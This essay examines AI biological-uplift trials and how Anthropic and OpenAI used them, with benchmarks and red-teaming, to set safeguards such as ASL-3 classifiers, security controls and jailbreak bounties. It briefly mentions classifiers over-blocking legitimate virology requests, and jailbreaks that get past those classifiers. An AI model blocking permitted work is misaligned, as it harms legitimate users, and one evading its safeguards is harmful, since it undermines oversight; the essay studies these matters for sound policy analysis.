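None of these studies directly tested whether a person's written score predicts their success in the laboratory. That would require the same people to write a plan, have it graded, and then try to carry it out. The UK institute came closest by checking some of its protocols in a laboratory, but this tested whether the grading was accurate, not whether a novice could carry out the work. For now, a company that measures a 2.5× gain on written plans has no sound way to estimate the gain in laboratory success.

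A novice also may not need to do the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* notes that some laboratories carry out experiments for remote customers, so trained staff or robots could follow a plan that a novice had written with AI. Results from written tests would then matter more than results from the bench. No trial has tested this arrangement.

### Trials that take longer than a model's life

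All these laboratory results come from models that developers have since replaced. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. Its participants got GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late for either to affect the outcome much. Active Site published the results in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The Los Alamos paper appeared in December 2025, more than a year after OpenAI released o1-preview.

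Randomized trials in medicine also lag behind model releases. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomized trial tested a model released 21 months earlier. The median was three months for preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

No laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest evidence is a reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and handle badly worded prompts better. They expect that new trials could find greater uplift. Parry and colleagues report, however, that forecasters who had seen the 2025 result predicted that only 7% of a model group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. These forecasters had greatly overestimated the 2025 models and may have overcorrected.

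Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, drew lessons from it for METR, a research group that tests AI models. Rigorous trials take longer than the short time between finishing a model and releasing it, so Righetti proposed running large ones about twice a year, separately from any release. Companies would still use benchmarks on each new model, and the trials would show how far those benchmarks could be trusted.

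The Los Alamos researchers similarly suggested that a few large trials could identify exactly where models help people, and that developers could then write automated tests for those points. The tests would be as fast as a benchmark, and their questions would be based on problems that beginners actually meet.

Righetti sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle to trials than money. Active Site's trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year, but its $1.9 million cost was less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark. Righetti also noted that adding another model to a trial is cheap once the participants are in place. That is true if participants can choose freely among the models, but measuring each model's effect would require a separate group for each.

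More frequent trials would also need better outcome measures. If one group's true rate of completing the core tasks were 1.42 times the other's, a trial would need about 1,200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Scoring how far each person gets would give much more statistical power with the same number of participants, and Active Site's data show that such a measure is practical.

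Righetti's schedule depends on companies being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it would not suit models such as Llama, whose files anyone can download. Even for an online model, safeguards take months to build. Righetti therefore wants companies to develop them before a trial shows that they are needed, and to decide in advance which results would require using them.

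## How trial results entered release decisions

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have weighed trial results together with automated tests and specialists' opinions. Neither company has published a rule that sets safeguards directly from an uplift ratio. In the best-known case, Anthropic chose stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed them.

### Early trials that left safeguards unchanged

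OpenAI's GPT-4 trial led to no change in safeguards. The model was already on sale, and OpenAI had not set a score that would require it to act. The GPT-4o trial apparently found a much larger benefit for novices, but OpenAI still rated that model's biological risk as Low.

When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the highest uplift ratio it considered acceptable was 2.8×. The measured ratio was about 2.1×, and Anthropic released the model under ASL-2, its baseline level of protection. ASL-2 included training models to refuse dangerous requests and guarding their files against opportunistic theft.

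Anthropic weighed the ratio alongside other evidence. Under its procedure, its Frontier Red Team tested a model and wrote a report, and a separate internal team criticized it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its CEO then chose the level of protection. According to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results were complicated enough that the two teams went through several rounds of feedback. For example, the model scored an inconclusive 69.7% on a long automated task. A score below 50% would have helped rule out the ASL-3 threshold, and one above 80% would have helped rule it in. Some specialists thought the model made too many critical errors for a whole plan to succeed, while others saw notable improvement in parts of its knowledge.

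According to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior safety staff warned Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, days before the planned release that the model might help someone create a biological weapon. They offered to finish more tests within 72 hours, but Amodei told them to take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The magazine mentions only "a series of tests", so the uplift trials may not have been part of that week's work.

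Anthropic listed the uplift it had observed among its reasons for speeding up work on classifiers, even though the result was below the limit and did not change the protections on the model in the trial. The company also warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

### Why Opus 4 got ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 did not

After that release, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger ASL-3 protections even if it had not established that the model needed them. It did so because it wanted the protections ready before it had to use them and expected the first version to need a lot of improvement, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The trial of Opus 4 therefore can't have prompted Anthropic's initial choice of ASL-3, though it could have given the company a reason to change it.

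*Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy required the higher standard if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. To release Opus 4 under the lower standard, Anthropic therefore had to show that the model was far enough below the threshold. A ratio of 2.53× from groups of 8 to 10 people was too close to 2.8× to show this.

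The trial was one of six kinds of evidence that Anthropic listed for the ASL-3 threshold. The table shows five of them.

| Evidence | Anthropic's marks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial with novices | 2.8× or below is acceptable | 2.1× (1.53× on the later rubric) | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long automated tasks | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 69.7% on one task | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% |
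| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of about 22% | Above | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 or 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Red-teaming by Deloitte | None fixed | Critical errors remained | Some improvement, but too little to increase harm | Substantially higher risk at some stages |
| **Protection chosen** | | ASL-2 | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |

Opus 4 stayed below the 2.8× limit in the trial but scored 83% on one of the automated tasks, which was above the mark for ruling ASL-3 in. Anthropic wrote that the automated results increased its concern, but it did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold. One reason for caution about the 83% was that the scoring allowed the model five attempts. Even so, Anthropic had set the mark itself, and exceeding it did not settle whether the model had reached the threshold, just as a ratio below 2.8×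 did not.

Red-teaming seems to have influenced the decision at least as much as the trial did. Several of Anthropic's outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic repeated this remark when it explained the decision, and also cited better performance on automated tasks.

The trial probably mattered more for Sonnet 4, because some of the other evidence was inconclusive. Both of the model's scores on the long automated tasks fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation. Sonnet 4 also beat the experts' average on the image questions, but Anthropic no longer found that test informative because earlier models had passed it too. The low uplift ratio favored ASL-2, as did Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4.

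This comparison is only as reliable as the earlier decision about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also rested on mixed evidence. The trial was a weak basis for reassurance because its groups were small and it tested an early version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic says uplift trials are typically used to show that a model has reached a threshold, but it used this one mainly to show that the model had not. A trial used that way has to be large enough to detect a dangerous effect if there is one.

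### What ASL-3 changed for users

The ASL-3 classifiers worked in real time and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop people from getting answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, which it thought a novice would need, rather than to stop someone from looking up a single, widely available fact.

Most customers probably noticed little effect from the classifiers, but biologists were more likely to have requests blocked. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a pre-release check in which the classifiers blocked all the material from an internal uplift trial and 72.3% of SecureBio's virology test. That test leaves out some clearly hazardous information, so many of its questions must resemble those virologists ask at work. Anthropic let organizations apply for exemptions and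 checked each applicant's legitimacy and security before granting one.

As the check also shows, a company can use conversations from a trial to test its classifiers, because the conversations are realistic examples of what a person might ask while planning an attack. Benchmarks are less suitable because their writers often omit the most dangerous questions.

Customers could not see other parts of ASL-3. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's files, including requiring two people to authorize access and limiting how fast data could leave its systems. It also offered outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous questions. Anthropic ran a small trial with a model whose safeguards an expert had bypassed, and participants did no better than people with only the internet.

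### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. Its framework requires safeguards before a High model is released, so this had much the same practical effect as a firm finding that the model had reached that level.

OpenAI based this decision on automated tests and specialists' opinions, not on a published uplift trial. It had last published a controlled trial 11 months earlier, for GPT-4o, and it raised its ratings for o1-preview and ChatGPT Agent without publishing another. Its published human trials therefore had little bearing on its decisions to strengthen safeguards.

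The two companies made similar decisions within about two months of each other, one with a trial of novices and the other without. If a company needs only a serious doubt to justify stronger protections, high benchmark scores and specialists' concerns can be enough. A trial matters more when the company wants to show that the protections are unnecessary.

### The CB-1 and CB-2 judgments of 2026

By 2026, Anthropic was treating its strongest models as having CB-1 capability, so it still had to determine whether they had reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It judged that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2. The virology protocol trial had little influence on this judgment because Anthropic now counted it as evidence about known weapons.

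Anthropic made the same judgment about the model behind Mythos 5 and Fable 5, though with less confidence. It gave more weight to the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment than to the generalist teams' strong results in the crop-disease exercise.

Fable 5's safeguards send questions on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. This choice of users and the announcement's emphasis on cyberattacks suggest that biological trials were not the main reason for the restriction.

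In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capability and fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It kept the biological safeguards from Fable 5 for the general version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic stated the CB-1 finding outright in the executive summary, whereas in May 2025 it had said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the equivalent threshold. It published no new planning trial with novices between the two statements.

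In 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections because it was uncertain whether Opus 4 had reached a threshold. In 2026, it left its biological safeguards unchanged despite uncertainty about whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2. One defense of this difference is that Anthropic had reached no conclusion about Opus 4 but did conclude that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. If that conclusion was well supported, keeping the same safeguards was reasonable.

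A less reassuring explanation is that precaution was easier in 2025 because the ASL-3 protections were nearly ready. The company's current policy has no fixed list of controls for a model that reaches the next level. How hard a safeguard is to build may affect what a company can do by a release date, but it doesn't change how dangerous the model is.

### The pause in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was a stronger measure than any that followed the published trials, but Anthropic's stated reason concerned its safeguards. Amodei said the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier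 model to address security*).

Amodei did not mention an uplift trial or single out biology when he explained the pause. Trials could still have influenced the decision indirectly, because how strong a classifier must be depends on what the model could do without it. However, Anthropic had run few controlled trials on its recent models.

To end the pause, Anthropic has to show that its classifiers have improved. A trial with a helpful-only model can't show this, because it measures the danger the classifiers are supposed to guard against. Attempts to break the classifiers would be more relevant evidence, as would trials in which participants use the model with its classifiers on.

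### Did the evidence justify ASL-3?

Three weeks after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg concluded in their analysis for Epoch AI that tests like Anthropic's were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They wrote that many benchmarks were too easy for current models, and that companies disclosed too little about their other tests for outsiders to judge them.

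Ho and Berg also considered two objections from people who doubt the danger. One is that written tests do not measure physical laboratory skill. The other is that an attacker needs equipment and a suitable laboratory, which are expensive and hard to obtain without attracting attention. They thought both objections had some force but neither was decisive. Virologists did not seem to regard physical skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

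Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. The tests had made the danger plausible, though not proven, and the company could not rule it out. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same argument in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. When the company is unsure whether a model could help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon, he said, "we want to bias towards caution".

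This reply is convincing for Opus 4. The classifiers covered a narrow subject, Anthropic expected them to need only moderate extra computation, and the company could remove them later. Wrongly releasing the model without them could have contributed to a catastrophe. When one mistake would be so much worse than the other, it makes sense to act on fairly weak evidence.

The argument is less helpful for deciding when to remove safeguards. Strong models now score too high on benchmarks for the results to rule out danger. If human trials are also too small to be reassuring, a company will always have some doubt and may never have grounds to remove a safeguard.

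### What could lower or withhold a safeguard

Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. The announcement did not specify what result would be enough.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Anthropic believes there is a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold. It runs a small trial that would give a result below the limit 90% of the time for a model under the threshold, but also 40% of the time for a model over it. A result below the limit would reduce the 20% chance to (0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9), or 10%. If a larger trial kept the 90% rate but missed a model over the threshold only 5% of the time, the same result would reduce the chance to about 1.4%.

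Whether this chance of danger is low enough to remove the safeguards depends on how much of a burden they are. If the burden is one-twentieth of the harm they would prevent with a dangerous model, they are worth keeping if the chance of danger is above 5%. Anthropic should keep them after the small trial but could remove them after the larger one. If the possible harm is 1,000 times the burden, the chance would have to fall below 0.1%, and neither trial would be enough to justify removing them.

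Under a precautionary approach, developers can remove a safeguard that imposes little burden only if they have strong evidence that it is unnecessary. A written trial could provide that evidence for a weak model. Planning an attack on paper is easier than carrying it out, so it would be reassuring if a large group of well-supported novices gained almost nothing from a helpful-only model. For a current frontier model, a written trial would probably show a sizable gain, and the evidence for removing safeguards would have to come from laboratory work.

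Active Site's trial came closest to justifying the removal of a safeguard, since it found no significant increase in the number of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, and Active Site published it nine months after Anthropic had activated ASL-3. By then, Anthropic had released several stronger models. Anthropic reasonably continued to treat its frontier models as having CB-1 capability, but it is hard to justify removing a safeguard with a slow trial when the models keep changing.

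Companies have justified lighter safeguards on other grounds. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2 partly because it resembled a model already on sale. Such a comparison is quick, but it can miss small increases in capability that add up over successive models.

Complaints from legitimate users are another reason to change safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company wanted to reduce false positives, in which a classifier stops a harmless request, and it continued to block sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic needed evidence that the classifiers could block less without letting through dangerous requests, but it did not need to show that the model was less dangerous than it had thought.

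Whether safeguards work is easier to test than whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a company can run a classifier on thousands of harmless and harmful requests in a day without recruiting participants. But the test depends on knowing which requests are harmful, and uplift trials can help with that. If novices gain most at one stage of planning, a company can concentrate its safeguards on that stage and restrict the others less.

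### Who interprets the thresholds

Precaution can keep safeguards in place without much evidence, but a company's freedom to interpret its own rules can also allow it to remove safeguards. Anthropic writes its policy, interprets it and judges whether it has complied. An uplift ratio therefore constrains the company only if the interpretation of that result stays fixed after the trial.

The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to make its models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" them. The company took this to mean that it had to identify the most likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged stricter readings that would require it to guard against unlikely routes too or stop every attack, but rejected them as disproportionate.

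Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on no more than about one day in five to ten. Whether this counts as robust depends largely on how long an attacker needs help. Someone who needs answers for months would keep losing access as Anthropic fixed each jailbreak, but someone who could get a useful plan in a day or two might need only one jailbreak.

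In Anthropic's own trial, Opus 4 greatly improved novices' plans within two days, although every plan still had a critical failure. Anthropic acknowledged that its assurance was weaker if attackers needed only brief help, but considered it less likely that brief help would be enough. It based this assumption mainly on expert consultation. A trial that varied how long participants had access to the model would have tested the assumption directly.

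Critics also accused Anthropic of leaving the next level undefined. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic's May 2025 policy did not publicly define ASL-4, yet the company announced it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for Opus 4.

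The complaint is fair, but the Opus 4 system card did describe the kind of ability that would call for ASL-4, namely substantially helping a moderately resourced state program. Anthropic called this work preliminary and said it might revise the description. A company can reasonably say that a model is far from a loosely defined threshold, but as models get closer, the exact definition and the date the company wrote it matter more.

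Anthropic changed the definition again in May 2026, making the replacement of scarce experts central to CB-2. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the changes to its policy, but outsiders still can't tell whether the old wording would have led to a different judgment about Mythos 5. Anthropic could show this by publishing its conclusion under both versions.

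Some changes are improvements. Keeping the 5× limit for consistency would have made no sense because it was unreachable, and Anthropic had a good scientific argument for tightening its threshold for critical failures. But the tighter threshold also meant that Mythos Preview's result no longer counted as a warning, and Anthropic had an interest in that outcome.

Secrecy makes such changes harder to check. Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results for security reasons, though it shares its complete assessment with its outside testing partners. It has since placed evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture inside the company, with what Johnson calls "employee-like access". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation covering testing, auditing and embedded evaluators across the industry.

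Embedded evaluators could compare a final judgment with the limits Anthropic set before testing, including any it keeps secret. They would need dated copies of those limits and every later revision. They would also need permission to publish a disagreement, since customers and governments could not otherwise tell whether the evaluators had accepted the company's interpretation.
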